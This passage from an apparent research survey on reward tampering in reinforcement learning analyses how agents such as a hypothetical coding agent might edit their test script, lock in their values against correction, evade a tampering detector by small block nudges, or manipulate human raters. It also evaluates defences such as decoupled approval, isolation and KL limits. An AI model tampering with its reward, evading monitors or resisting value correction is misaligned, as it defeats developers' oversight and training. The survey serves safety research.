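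To restrain itself in this way, the agent must already value something other than reward, understand how updates would change it, and control its own exploration almost perfectly. If the coding agent refuses to edit the script in 999 of every 1,000 attempts, it will still make about 1,000 edits in a run of a million attempts. If it honestly solves 60% of its tasks, the first edits each have an advantage of about 0.4, and each makes the next more likely. The agent must also acquire its foresight before training reinforces an edit. Turner proposes keeping the reward button out of reach until the agent has that foresight.

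Another critic questioned whether the agent in the maze example is coherent. If it can predict that the blueberry will cause a large update, it has in effect predicted a large reward, and an agent that plans would go and get the blueberry. The critic was willing to bet that EfficientZero, an algorithm that plans with a learned model, would do so. A defender of Turner replied that the agent's choices follow its learned values, which can differ from the reward it predicts. The critic answered that in EfficientZero, planning corrects those values. Whether the agent would go for the blueberry depends on the algorithm, and an experiment could settle the question for any particular one.

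A more serious difficulty is that an agent trying to keep its goals may have a reason to tamper. One commenter noted that earlier work on learned goals predicts that the raspberry-lover would take the blueberry to go on loving raspberries. Byrnes attributed the difference to how updates work. He had in mind an agent that learns as it acts, as people do, with reward strengthening particular desires. That agent protects its goals by avoiding reward for anything else. The earlier work was mostly about training without a world model, with updates after each complete attempt. In that setting, which is closer to evolution, a policy protects itself by earning as much reward as it can.

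Policy-gradient training of language models resembles the second arrangement, since it often assigns a single advantage to a whole attempt. A coding agent that understood this might edit the script to preserve an unrelated goal. For such models, the goal-preservation argument could support either restraint or tampering, depending on what the agent believes an update will change.

An agent that does not pursue reward could still cause problems for developers by protecting its current values, and it might take over the reward channel to do so. Byrnes is glad that agents might avoid wireheading permanently, but he warns that an agent could use the same foresight to lock in its values before they are what its programmers want. In his earlier post he expects a planner, by default, to sabotage the mechanism that edits its desires as soon as it can, unless its designers have made it approve of that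 mechanism. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner shaped the 2022 essay, remarked there that an AI would probably want control of the reward button to stop unwanted changes to its values.

### Whether training has to wait for the agent to tamper

In a September 2022 essay, the AI alignment researcher Leo Gao argued the opposing case from the learning algorithm. When an agent runs on a computer inside the world it acts on, some policies would bypass the reward function and set the stored reward to a huge number. These policies earn the most reward of any, so Gao concluded that a sufficiently powerful reinforcement learning algorithm would tend to select them, whatever the current policy is.

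A commenter agreed that training would reinforce such behaviour, but only if the agent produces it. They compared this to a program with two branches, where training computes each update from the branch that ran, without information about what the other would have done. Arguments about which policy is best therefore leave out how much each update depends on the existing policy. The commenter expected this to hold however strong the algorithm was, particularly if the policy was clever enough to protect its own interests.

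The reply was that this assumes a weak algorithm, one that observes the current policy and makes small adjustments to it. At the other extreme, the learning algorithm could be a huge network with a detailed model of the world, choosing which policies to run as experiments. A milder example is a brain whose reward circuitry plans a little and steers its owner towards addictive things that the rest of the brain hasn't yet recognised as addictive. A further point in the reply was that training might also favour caring about the stored number if that was the simplest policy. The commenter accepted that sophisticated algorithms are possible, but distrusted simplicity-based predictions about neural networks.

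For the policy-gradient methods described here, the commenter is right that an edit the agent never makes adds nothing to the update. Developers can check which algorithm a run uses, so this part of the dispute is easier to settle than most. But researchers may change the algorithm. *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* accepts a narrow version of Turner's claim, that current methods do not necessarily produce a system that acts to maximise reward, but points out that capabilities researchers are trying to build systems that do. When an agent settles for less reward than it could get, they have a reason to change how it explores or learns.

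### What Turner changed in 2025

By 2025 people were asking Turner whether the frequent "reward hacking" of language models had proved him wrong. In December of that year he replied in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*. He argues that his 2022 essay was about agents that try to raise the reward signal for its own sake, whereas most of what people call reward hacking is specification gaming. He still holds that reward is not by definition an agent's goal, and that reward functions in realistic settings don't represent goals. He still predicts that reinforcement learning won't spontaneously produce a reward optimiser, and he has published a test that could prove him wrong.

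But he withdraws one of his arguments. In 2022 he had reasoned that reward could become an agent's main goal only if the agent started seeking it early in training, when other goals are still forming, and that an agent wouldn't yet know what reward was at that stage. By the time it found out, it would already care about other things, much as people grow attached to friends and interests long before they hear about the brain's reward system.

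This may describe a robot that starts with a random network, but it doesn't describe a language model, which has already read about reward during pretraining, when it learned to predict enormous amounts of text. The model can therefore reason about reward on its first attempt in reinforcement learning. If it does so on a successful attempt, the update can strengthen that reasoning along with everything else that led to the success. Turner's own account of reinforcement implies this. In 2022 he noted that he hadn't yet analysed the effect of pretraining, and he now says he didn't understand language models deeply enough then.

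Turner gives other reasons for thinking reward optimisers more likely than he once did. A model may have learned from its training text that smart AIs always want reward, come to see itself as a smart AI, and act accordingly. He also now thinks it is easier than he had believed to give language models the goals their developers choose. That would make it easy to produce a reward optimiser on purpose, perhaps just by telling the model to prioritise reward.

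### What remains of the case for language models

Turner's point that reward-seeking doesn't follow from the definition of reinforcement learning still holds, and some people who expect a great deal of reward-seeking accept it. Olli Järviniemi, who ranked the 2022 essay among the best posts of its year, later clarified that he thinks various forms of reward-seeking are very likely, but he still agrees with Turner on this point.

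Pretraining removes the assurance that other goals will form first. The outcome now depends more on how often a model reasons about reward when reinforcement learning begins, and on whether that reasoning helps it earn reward. Geodesic calls this dependence on a model's first strategies "rich-get-richer". If a model starts with a firm habit of doing what users ask, the same dynamic can protect it from reward-seeking, provided the habit earns about as much reward.

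There is some evidence that training can make models pay more attention to reward. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* compares versions of a model from the training that led to OpenAI's o3. As reinforcement learning for capability went on, the model increasingly followed hints about what would earn reward when those hints conflicted with its instructions. The released o3 did so less often. Following a hint is not tampering, though, and the researchers say they couldn't tell whether the model wanted reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. Turner raises the same problem about models that mention reward in their written reasoning. The word may mean only "doing well", or the model may be repeating a pattern from its training data.

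Commenters on Turner's 2025 post disagreed about whether a language model would ever come to want the literal reward. One thought it would be very hard for a model to stumble on a way to overwrite its stored reward in a commercial training system, so training would have little chance to reinforce the motive. Another found it quite plausible that a model would come to want the reward, and questioned the comparison with people who refuse drugs. Many of those people may refuse because drugs are a poor way to get reward over a lifetime, rather than to protect their values. A model that could raise its reward without the damage drugs do would not have that reason to refuse.

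Even if Turner is right that trained agents will seldom want reward for its own sake, they can still learn to wirehead out of habit, because by his own account a rewarded edit to the test script makes further edits more likely. To prevent this, a developer has to block such edits or keep them from earning reward.

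## The case that design can remove the incentive or the opportunity

A developer can remove the coding agent's access to the test script, or arrange training so that the agent gains nothing by editing it. Most proposed designs do the latter. Each of them has to assume something about the reward channel because of the no-free-lunch theorem.

### Judging the future by the present reward function

Everitt and colleagues trace one incentive to tamper to a single subscript in the agent's objective. Suppose an agent is planning at step k and its work ends at step m. Let S_t be the state of the world at step t, and Θ_t the reward function in force at that step, such as the test script in whatever condition the agent has left it. A standard agent maximises the sum on the left. An agent built for current-reward-function optimisation maximises the one on the right:

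$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_t)\qquad\text{or}\qquad\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

The standard agent scores each future state with the script as it will be at that point, while the current-reward agent scores every future state with the script as it is now. Suppose the coding agent has ten tasks left and honestly solves 60% of them, so honest work is worth 6 under either objective. It could instead spend one task editing the script and hand in empty files for the other nine. That plan is worth 9 under the standard objective but 0 under the current-reward objective, because the present script would fail every empty file. Editing the script and then working honestly is worth only 5.4 under the current-reward objective, because the edit uses up one task.

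Everitt and colleagues generalise this with causal diagrams. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if a chain of causes runs from its action, through that thing, to the reward it is maximising. Under the standard objective, such a chain runs through the future script. Under the other objective, future scripts do not determine the reward, but they still determine what the agent will do later. An agent that takes this into account has a reason to keep the script as it is, even if the developer wants to fix a bug in it.

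Everitt and colleagues give the example of a grid in which the agent should collect diamonds but starts with a reward function that favours rocks. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects the function. A standard agent rewrites the function to reward both and collects both. A current-reward agent that anticipates its own later changes avoids the user and collects rocks, which they also count as tampering. An agent that plans as if its present reward function would govern all its later actions behaves as intended. It neither avoids the user nor rewrites the function, and it ends up collecting diamonds.

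The guarantee for this last agent assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions, and that it scores states of the world, not the reward function itself. The first assumption fails if other people can read the reward function, because the agent might then change the function to convince them that it will cooperate.

The design also leaves the agent free to tamper with the reward function's inputs. A self-driving car could exploit a fault in its satellite receiver to appear to have arrived, and its current reward function would give that a high reward. To prevent this, Everitt and colleagues consider computing reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. But the reward function must then interpret those beliefs correctly, or the agent can gain reward by entering belief states that the function misinterprets.

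Policy-gradient training doesn't require the agent to plan with a reward function. The nearest equivalent is to score every attempt with an untouched copy of the original reward script, which the developer must keep where the agent can't alter it.

### Approval for an action the agent did not take

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind, 2020) tested whether agents would tamper with their reward when the whole reward channel was within their reach. The agent gathers apples in a simulated 3D world, and its feedback is stored as the distance between two blocks. The blocks are ordinary objects, so the agent can change its feedback by pushing them.

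In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) used this world to test a change to the training procedure. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks a supervisor how good the other would be in the same situation. Training reinforces only the action the agent asked about. If the action it carried out changes the feedback, the change affects whichever action the agent happened to ask about, so the tampering action gets no credit for it.

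Write δ(s, k) for the supervisor's true approval of action k in situation s, and c for the amount by which tampering raises the feedback. The expected update is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k)+c)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big]+\mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big]$$

The split on the right is valid because the two draws are independent. The final expectation is zero because the action probabilities sum to 1, so they can't all increase at once. So on average, training proceeds as if nobody had touched the feedback.

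In the main experiment, small apples were worth 1 each, and a large one behind a locked door was worth 10. The results were averages over two training runs:

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
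| True reward, delivered outside the world | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row gained nothing from moving the blocks, so its 6% is a rough measure of accidental tampering. Decoupled approval matched it, though a version of decoupled approval for Q-learning, a different learning algorithm, only got down to 12%. Much of the improvement came even without decoupling, from approval that judged each action separately and so gave the agent no reason to look ahead. An agent trained with this approval alone collected apples until its route brought it next to a block, and then picked the block up.

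The detector caught every case of tampering by a separate standard agent. But an agent trained against the detector learned to nudge the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered in 46% of episodes without setting it off.

The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the feedback on every question, which Uesato and colleagues consider too strong for many real settings. The assumption fails for what they call self-aggrandising actions, which raise the feedback specifically for questions about themselves. Suppose our coding agent edits the script so that it awards 1 to any attempt containing an edit. Honest work has an average approval of 0.6, an edit deserves 0, and the agent edits with probability p. A question about editing scores 1 only if the agent also makes an edit at the same step, so its average score is p. Training therefore favours editing over honest work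 only if p exceeds 0.6, and it won't while edits are rare. But this calculation assumes that the script is restored after each step. If the change is permanent, one edit corrupts the answer to every later question.

Decoupled approval also needs a supervisor who can judge the long-term effects of actions the agent doesn't take. In the experiments, the supervisor was a neural network already trained on the true reward, and it filled this role for roughly 100 million steps.

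### Screening each new experience

Turner's raspberry-loving agent stays out of the maze because it foresees what eating the blueberry would do to it. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, build comparable foresight into the training algorithm, so the agent doesn't need its own. Their method works with algorithms that learn from stored experience, and it keeps a model of reward and an estimate of long-term value, both fitted to the experience so far.

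When an experience brings a reward that the reward model did not predict, the algorithm trains two copies of the agent for the same number of updates, one on the existing store of experiences and the other on that store plus the new experience. It then predicts how each copy would behave and scores the predicted behavior with the current reward model and value estimate. The algorithm adds the experience to the store only if the copy trained on it scores at least as well as the other. In a version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid, a switch changes the observed reward for a rock from −1 to +10. A copy trained on this experience pursues rocks, but the current reward model still scores rocks at −1, so the algorithm discards the experience.

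If each copy's score is always within ε of its true return, admitting an experience makes the agent at most 2ε worse than leaving it out would have. The worst case occurs when one copy's score is ε too high and the other's is ε too low. This bound covers a single admission, and a long run includes many, so small losses could add up. Opryshko and colleagues also acknowledge that nothing guarantees a small ε.

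On all four grid tasks and all three simulated robots, the method did about as well as an agent trained on the true reward, while the unmodified algorithms learned to exploit the false one. On the robots, training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long.

One of their control experiments complicates the result. They dropped the comparison between copies and trained the agent on a frozen reward model, fitted beforehand, that had never learned from the exploit. In five of the seven tasks, this was enough to match the agent trained on the true reward. The comparison mattered where the frozen model contained errors. In one grid task, for example, a supervisor who is sometimes absent punishes the agent for taking a shortcut, and without the comparison the agent went back to exploiting the supervisor's absence.

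The method therefore depends on a clean start. For the grid tasks, the experimenters first trained the agent in a version without the exploit. In the one task where they varied the length of this training, 300 steps were enough in every run, but without any, the method did no better than the unprotected algorithm. The method also doesn't solve the problem that current-reward-function optimisation leaves open. In one task, a bucket makes every tomato look watered, and the method avoided this exploit only when the experimenters supplied a model of the world that the bucket couldn't distort.

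### An update that runs out

In *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, Turner and Michael Einhorn suggest changing the update rule. In their example, an agent gets a reward of 10 for eating pizza and 100 for wireheading, and it already wireheads 99% of the time. If the agent wireheads with probability p, its average reward is 100p + 10(1 − p). Under the ordinary rule, the advantage of wireheading is its reward minus this average, which is 90(1 − p). This is positive for every p below 1, so training keeps pushing p towards 1.

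Instead of the average, their alternative subtracts the reward that the agent has learned to expect from the particular action it took. In the simplest version, the expectation starts at zero and becomes exact after one try. Wireheading then gets a single push of 100 and pizza a single push of 10, after which neither reward is a surprise and the updates stop. Each push adds to the logarithm of the action's odds, so the final odds of wireheading against pizza are

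$$\frac{0.99}{0.01}\,e^{100-10}=99\,e^{90}\approx 10^{41}$$

The post gives the final probability of pizza as 0.02%, which doesn't follow from its own rule. If an agent that starts with a one-in-a-million chance of wireheading tries it once, it also ends up wireheading almost always. The new rule leaves the agent's preference finite, but with these rewards it doesn't prevent wireheading.

The limit restrains the agent much more when rewards are smaller. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the coding agent faces a task that it always fails when it works honestly. An edit with an initial probability of one in a million ends at less than three in a million, because the odds grow by a factor of e, about 2.7. The same limit also restrains honest learning. On an easier task, a correct function that the agent writes 10% of the time rises only to about 23%. If the developer multiplies all rewards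 by ten, the correct function rises to more than 99.9%, but the edit on the hard task rises to about 2%. One commenter raised the related worry that when one action saves a life and another is murder, a developer wants complete certainty about which the agent will choose, not a mixture of the two.

Einhorn also tried the rule on a small network similar to a language model, which played the prisoner's dilemma against its own past moves. Standard training found the best strategy immediately, but the new rule produced mixed strategies that varied between trials and may have been drifting towards random play. Einhorn accepts that the rule may not work well for training large language models.

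### Staying close to a trusted policy

Developers of language models often limit how far reinforcement learning can move a model from the one they started with. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the trained policy gives a whole attempt x the probability P(x) and the trusted policy gives it Q(x), then

$$\mathrm{KL}=\sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The unit is the nat. A limit on this quantity gives a limit on tampering. Let p₀ be the probability that an attempt by the trusted policy contains tampering, and p the same probability after training. Sorting attempts into those with tampering and those without can't increase the divergence, so

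$$\mathrm{KL}\;\ge\;p\ln\frac{p}{p_0}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-p_0}$$

Splitting the logarithms gives p ln(1/p₀), plus a term in 1 − p₀ that is never negative, plus p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is never below −ln 2. Therefore KL ≥ p ln(1/p₀) − ln 2, and

$$p\;\le\;\frac{\mathrm{KL}+\ln 2}{\ln(1/p_0)}$$

Suppose the trusted policy tampers once in a million attempts. A divergence of 1 nat allows tampering in up to about 12% of attempts, and 10 nats allow about 77%. The formula's bounds are slightly loose. The exact maxima are about 9.5% and 76%, and a policy reaches them if training changes only how often it tampers. To guarantee a rate below 0.1%, the developer would have to hold the divergence to about 0.006 nats per attempt, so the policy could learn very little.

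These are totals for a whole attempt. Even a low average of 0.01 nats per word adds up to 10 nats over an attempt of 1,000 words.

Developers often use a penalty instead of a fixed limit. The common objective, given in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), is the expected reward minus β times the divergence. The best policy under this objective multiplies the trusted probability of each attempt by e^(reward/β) and rescales. In the earlier example of a hard task on which only an edit earns the reward of 1, the probability of the edit rises from one in a million to about 2% with β = 0.1, and to 99.8% with β = 0.05. If tampering can set the stored reward to any number, no fixed β is large enough to keep tampering unlikely. *Catastrophic Goodhart* draws a similar conclusion for heavy-tailed reward errors, where enormous errors are not rare enough to ignore.

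Measuring the divergence in the other direction, from the trusted policy to the trained one, makes the problem worse. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that the strategy with the highest reward then gets almost all the probability once its lead in reward is large enough compared with β. By its formula, an edit with a lead of 1 gets at least 90% of the probability when β = 0.1, however small its starting probability, as long as it was not zero.

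Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, found that penalties worked poorly in practice. Their agent was a language model playing a teacher, rewarded for how positive the student's replies sounded. Once it discovered a strategy with high enough reward, a constant penalty no longer restrained it, and a penalty strong enough to do so kept it from learning at all. They instead gave it a fixed budget for each conversation. With a budget of 20 nats, it learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5. With 10 nats, it did the same less reliably. In both cases, the agent used much of its budget early to switch to silence, and staying silent afterwards used little more.

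This is specification gaming, not tampering, but it shows a problem with the word "trusted". A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. But the starting model had only learned to imitate real conversations. In an unfamiliar situation, an imitator can't be sure what people would do, so it gives some probability to things they would never do. The p₀ in the bound above is therefore the imitator's probability of tampering, which can be higher than that of the people it imitates.

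Cohen and colleagues prove a general version for an idealised imitator that weighs every computable hypothesis. After an event that has never happened before, a policy can earn nearly the highest possible reward while its divergence from the imitator stays within a bound that depends on how simply the event and the goal can be described. More examples of good behaviour help extremely slowly. Nobody can build this imitator, so the theorem is more a warning about a direction of progress than a description of current models.

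Closeness to a trusted policy gives a worst-case guarantee only when the trusted policy gives an action a probability of exactly zero, because any policy at a finite divergence from it must also give that action zero probability. But neural networks ordinarily give every possible word at least a tiny probability. Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis allows, and asks a person for help when the hypotheses disagree. They don't yet know how to compute a practical version.

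Keeping a policy close to the starting policy can also exclude good behaviour. Opryshko and colleagues measured divergence between the situations that the policies visit, and checked whether any penalty weight would rank the desired policy above both the cautious starting policy and the exploiting one. No weight did so in any of ten runs of the rocks-and-diamonds task. In the absent-supervisor task, such a weight existed in 40% to 100% of runs, depending on how they measured divergence.

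### Keeping the grader out of reach

Isolating the reward process from the agent removes the opportunity to tamper with it, whatever the agent's objective. Kumar and colleagues point out that much of reinforcement learning already works this way. In a simulated game, the reward travels outside the simulation, and robotics laboratories often keep the computers that calculate reward away from the area where the robot moves.

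Moving the test script to another machine keeps the coding agent from editing the stored copy. But the script still has to run the agent's function, and code that runs inside the same program may be able to change the script in memory. The developer should therefore run the function separately and pass only its answers to the script. Then the agent can affect its score only through the answers, unless it finds a flaw in the machines or the software that separates them. Everitt and colleagues think a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences. They don't expect isolation or encryption to hold indefinitely, so they prefer to remove the incentive to tamper.

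There is no test script for grading a news summary, so the developer may use another language model as the grader. Isolation can protect that model's parameters, but the grader still has to read what the agent wrote. Text that misleads a fixed grader is specification gaming, since the grader is working as built. But if the developer later retrains the grader on the agent's output, that text changes the grader itself, so the agent could tamper with the grader without editing any files.

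With human raters, this happens without any retraining, because what people read can change what they believe and want. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a personal assistant that steers its user towards addictive games. The user's preferences become easier to satisfy and the ratings go up, although the user would not have endorsed the change beforehand.

Checking such a channel from outside can be expensive. In another of their examples, an AI runs a trading firm with hard-to-value assets and subtly alters the calculation of profit. The owners could expose this by regularly selling everything for cash, but the sales would be very costly. A developer can also train only on data collected before the agent acts, which leaves the agent little or no chance to influence its feedback. Kumar and colleagues expect that in practice developers will alternate between collecting data and training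 on it, which lets the agent influence its feedback again.

How fully a developer can isolate the supervisor from the agent depends on the task. Isolation is easier when the task is to move objects than when the agent has to talk to the supervisor. A developer can block almost every way a date-sorting function could tamper with its score, but an assistant that people rate for its advice has to influence its raters to do its job.

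## How exploration can sample tampering before an agent can pursue it

If a developer has to leave part of the reward channel within the agent's reach, training can't directly reinforce a way of tampering until the agent has tried it. Turner hopes that an agent will understand what tampering would do to it before it first tries. His critics doubt that the understanding will come first, or that the order matters much. Much of this dispute depends on how likely each attempt at a task is to include tampering, how many attempts the training run includes, and how much more reward tampering brings than honest work.

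### The chance of a first edit

Let p be the probability that a single attempt at a task, called an episode, contains tampering. If p stays the same and the episodes are independent, the probability of tampering at least once in N episodes is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

Suppose the coding agent needs five steps to tamper: list the files in the folder, open the test script, find the line that reports the result, change that line to always report success, and hand in its work without undoing the change. An agent that tries unfamiliar commands roughly at random might take each step with a probability of 1%, given that it has taken the previous steps. The probability of tampering in one episode is then p = 0.01⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰. The chance that the agent tampers at least once in 1,000 episodes is about one in ten million, and it would need about seven billion episodes for that chance to reach 50%.

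A pretrained language model has already learned what test scripts are and how programmers change them. If it takes each of the five steps with a probability of 30%, the probability of an edit in one episode is p = 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.0024. The chance of at least one edit reaches 50% after about 285 episodes and 91% after 1,000. Making each step 30 times as likely makes the whole sequence about 24 million times as likely.

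These figures cover one route to tampering, and the total probability is higher if there are others. They also assume that p stays fixed until the first edit, which is unlikely here because some of the steps are useful for honest work. An agent that lists the files and opens the test script learns what its function has to do, so training may reinforce both steps. If training raises the probability of each to 90% while the other three steps stay at 1%, p goes from 10⁻¹⁰ to about 8 × 10⁻⁷. The chance of an edit in a million episodes then rises from one in ten thousand to better than even, before any tampering has been rewarded. Turner's StarCraft glitch, which takes 300 precise actions, is a poor guide to such cases because those actions presumably do nothing for the agent until the last one succeeds.

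The developer's sampling settings also affect how likely an agent is to sample tampering. At a temperature of 1, a language model picks each word with the probability its policy gives. At a temperature of 2, the odds between any two options become the square root of the original odds. If each step is a choice between two options, a 1% step becomes a 9% step, and the five-step sequence becomes about 60,000 times as likely. Developers can also discard the least likely words before sampling, which may reduce the probability of a step to exactly zero. The probability stays at zero only until training on something else makes the discarded words likely enough to be kept.

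### What an edit is worth to training

Once the agent has sampled an edit, training reinforces it only if it earns more than the average reward. If honest work succeeds with probability h and edits are rare, a successful edit has an advantage of about 1 − h, which is 0.95 on a task the agent solves 5% of the time and 0.05 on one it solves 95% of the time.

How much monitoring is needed to discourage editing depends on h, the rate at which the agent solves a task honestly. If a monitor catches a fraction c of the edits and scores them 0, an edit earns 1 − c on average, and training favours editing only if 1 − c is greater than h. If the agent solves 60% of its tasks honestly, the monitor needs to catch a little over 40% of edits for training to favour honest attempts. On tasks that the agent solves honestly only 5% of the time, it has to catch more than 95%.

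Many developers train language models on groups of attempts at the same task. When the agent is already good at a task, training often doesn't reinforce an edit. If the agent's success rate is h and one attempt in a group of 16 has an edit, the other 15 all succeed with probability h¹⁵. For h = 0.99 this is 86%, and in those groups every advantage is zero. On a task the agent can't do, all 16 attempts fail in every group without an edit, so the advantages are again zero and the agent learns nothing from the reward until the first edit. Some training recipes refill each batch with groups in which the scores differ, to avoid wasting computation. On impossible tasks, only groups with an edit pass this filter.

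Another common step makes the effect larger. In group-normalised training, the program divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one attempt in 16 earns 1 and the others earn 0, the mean is 1/16 and the standard deviation is √15/16, so the advantage of the lone success is

$$\frac{1-\tfrac{1}{16}}{\sqrt{15}/16}=\sqrt{15}\approx 3.9$$

Without the division, its advantage would be about 0.94. If half the attempts in a group succeed, each success has a normalised advantage of 1. A lone edit on a task where every honest attempt fails therefore gets nearly four times the weight of an ordinary success on a task of medium difficulty.

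### How fast a rare action grows

The size of one push isn't enough to work out how long a rare action takes to become common. The simplest case has two actions, tampering with probability p and honest work with probability 1 − p. Tampering brings Δ more reward on average. A softmax policy stores a number called a logit for each action, and the action's probability is proportional to e raised to its logit. We call the logit of tampering u and the logit of honest work v.

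The average reward is pΔ above that of honest work, so tampering has an advantage of (1 − p)Δ and honest work has one of −pΔ. In its 2026 toy models of initialisation, Geodesic derives the average push on each logit as the action's probability multiplied by its advantage. With a learning rate of α, each update therefore raises u by αΔp(1 − p) and lowers v by the same amount. Since p changes by p(1 − p) for each unit of change in u − v,

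$$\frac{dp}{dt}=2\alpha\Delta\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

For small p, the growth is proportional to p². One factor of p appears because the agent seldom samples the action, and the other because a given change in the logits moves the probability of a rare action only slightly.

Some algorithms remove the first of these factors. The natural policy gradient, which rescales each step by how much it changes the agent's behaviour, moves a softmax logit in proportion to the advantage alone. With a learning rate of η, the growth then follows the replicator equation, which biologists use for a type that spreads through a population:

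$$\frac{dp}{dt}=\eta\Delta\,p(1-p)$$

With both learning rates at 0.1 and Δ = 1, the average number of updates needed to bring tampering up to half of all attempts is as follows:

| Starting probability | Softmax policy gradient | Replicator growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 66 | 22 |
| 0.01 | 540 | 46 |
| 0.001 | 5,060 | 69 |
| 0.000001 | 5,000,000 | 138 |

An action that starts out half as likely needs only seven more updates under replicator growth, but twice as many updates under the ordinary policy gradient. Making tampering a thousand times rarer therefore delays it very little under replicator growth and a lot under the policy gradient. The slower growth is also hard to notice while it is happening. Starting from a tampering rate of 0.001, the softmax policy spends about 4,500 of its 5,060 updates below 1%, so a developer who inspects a few dozen attempts now and then would often find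 no tampering.

Neither equation describes a large neural network well. The network has no separate logit for tampering, and an update to one action's probability changes many others. Developers also tend to use optimisers that divide each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient, so small gradients don't produce proportionally small steps. The equations are mainly useful for showing how much depends on a detail that discussions of wireheading seldom mention.

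Both curves also start rising immediately because they follow the average update, whereas a real run depends on the attempts it samples. With p = 0.001 and 16 attempts per update, an edit appears in about one of every 62 updates. That update pushes the agent towards tampering about 62 times as strongly as the average update, and the others do nothing to favour tampering over honest work. With p = 10⁻¹⁰, almost no run of realistic length samples an edit, so the smooth curve is an average over a vast number of runs, almost all of which contain no edits.

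### How many successes it takes

In the equations, each success makes an action only slightly more likely, so a single edit may not be enough for the agent to learn to tamper. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured how many times a rare action must succeed before the agent learns it. They studied a legitimate action rather than tampering, but an update based only on reward works the same way for both.

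One experiment used small language models trained from scratch on millions of text puzzles. In one type of puzzle, a locked chest blocks the way out of a room. A key usually opens the chest but fails one time in five by chance. In a small share of games the key never works, and the player needs a hammer. After two failures with the key, the hammer is the better choice. Because the experimenters wrote all the training games, they could set how often the player switched to the hammer at that point, from once in 23 decisions to once in 23,000. They then trained the models by reinforcement learning, with a reward for leaving the room in time.

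When the training games had shown the switch in at most one in 232 decisions, none of 90 runs learned it. Because training kept rewarding the key, it reduced the small probability that the model gave to the hammer by between a quarter and a half. Across all levels of rarity, 138 of 210 runs learned to switch for none of the nine kinds of obstacle tested, 53 learned to switch for all nine, and only 19 learned to switch for some of them.

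The expected number of groups with at least one attempt that switched and won, which the experimenters could calculate before training, predicted which runs would learn the switch. If each attempt has probability q of switching and winning, the sampling formula above gives a group of n attempts a probability of 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ of containing at least one such win. Adding up these probabilities over the whole run gives the expected number of successful groups. One run in ten learned the switch when this number was about 10, half did when it was about 35, and nine in ten did when it was about 80.

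The count shows that the 90 runs were too short for any of them to learn to switch. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues then gave the models four or eight times as many attempts at the level of one decision in 232, and 15 of 20 runs learned to switch, almost exactly the number the researchers had predicted. The absence of tampering in a short run is therefore weak evidence about a longer one.

The coding agent can edit the script long before editing becomes a habit. Suppose edits always succeed on tasks where honest work fails, and the agent edits with probability 0.0024 on each attempt. A group of 16 attempts then contains an edit about 3.8% of the time. In 1,000 episodes, or 62 groups, the agent will almost certainly edit the script at least once, but the expected number of groups with a successful edit is only 2.4. Reaching 35 such groups would take nearly 15,000 episodes, or 350 billion if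 the probability were 10⁻¹⁰.

The threshold of 35 successful groups was found in one artificial world with one training recipe, and changing the recipe changed the threshold. Runs with a lower learning rate or a simpler optimiser needed two or three times as many successful groups. Dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation raised the threshold by about half, though the calculation for a lone success might suggest that it would fall. This may be because the division also magnifies updates from groups in which the familiar action did well. The largest model had 85 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. A first attempt with a 7-billion-parameter model ended before reinforcement learning because the model couldn't play whole games reliably.

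Two other results should worry a developer who relies on tampering being rare. In one run, the model never tried the hammer on one of the nine obstacles, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points because it had learned from the other obstacles to try the second tool when the first one fails. An agent could learn to edit a script it has never edited through the same kind of transfer, which was discussed earlier. Also, failing to learn the switch in one run gave little protection against learning it later. When the experimenters continued training from such runs, 21 of 30 learned to switch, compared with 9 of 10 that started from the original model, a difference that could be due to chance.

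### When the first few samples decide

Geodesic's toy models include failure as a third possible outcome, alongside tampering and honest work. A faithful attempt earns 0.8 on average because the model can solve 80% of its tasks. A hack, meaning anything that earns the reward without doing the task, always earns 1.

A hack that starts out rare is reinforced more slowly at first than a faithful attempt, even though its reward is higher. Suppose the agent makes a faithful attempt 10% of the time for a reward of 0.8, hacks 0.1% of the time for a reward of 1, and otherwise gets no reward. The average reward is 0.081, so the faithful attempt has an advantage of 0.719 and the hack has an advantage of 0.919. Multiplying each advantage by its action's probability gives expected logit gradients of 0.072 for the faithful attempt and 0.0009 for the hack. The faithful attempt's logit therefore rises 78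 times as fast, and the agent learns to do its tasks.

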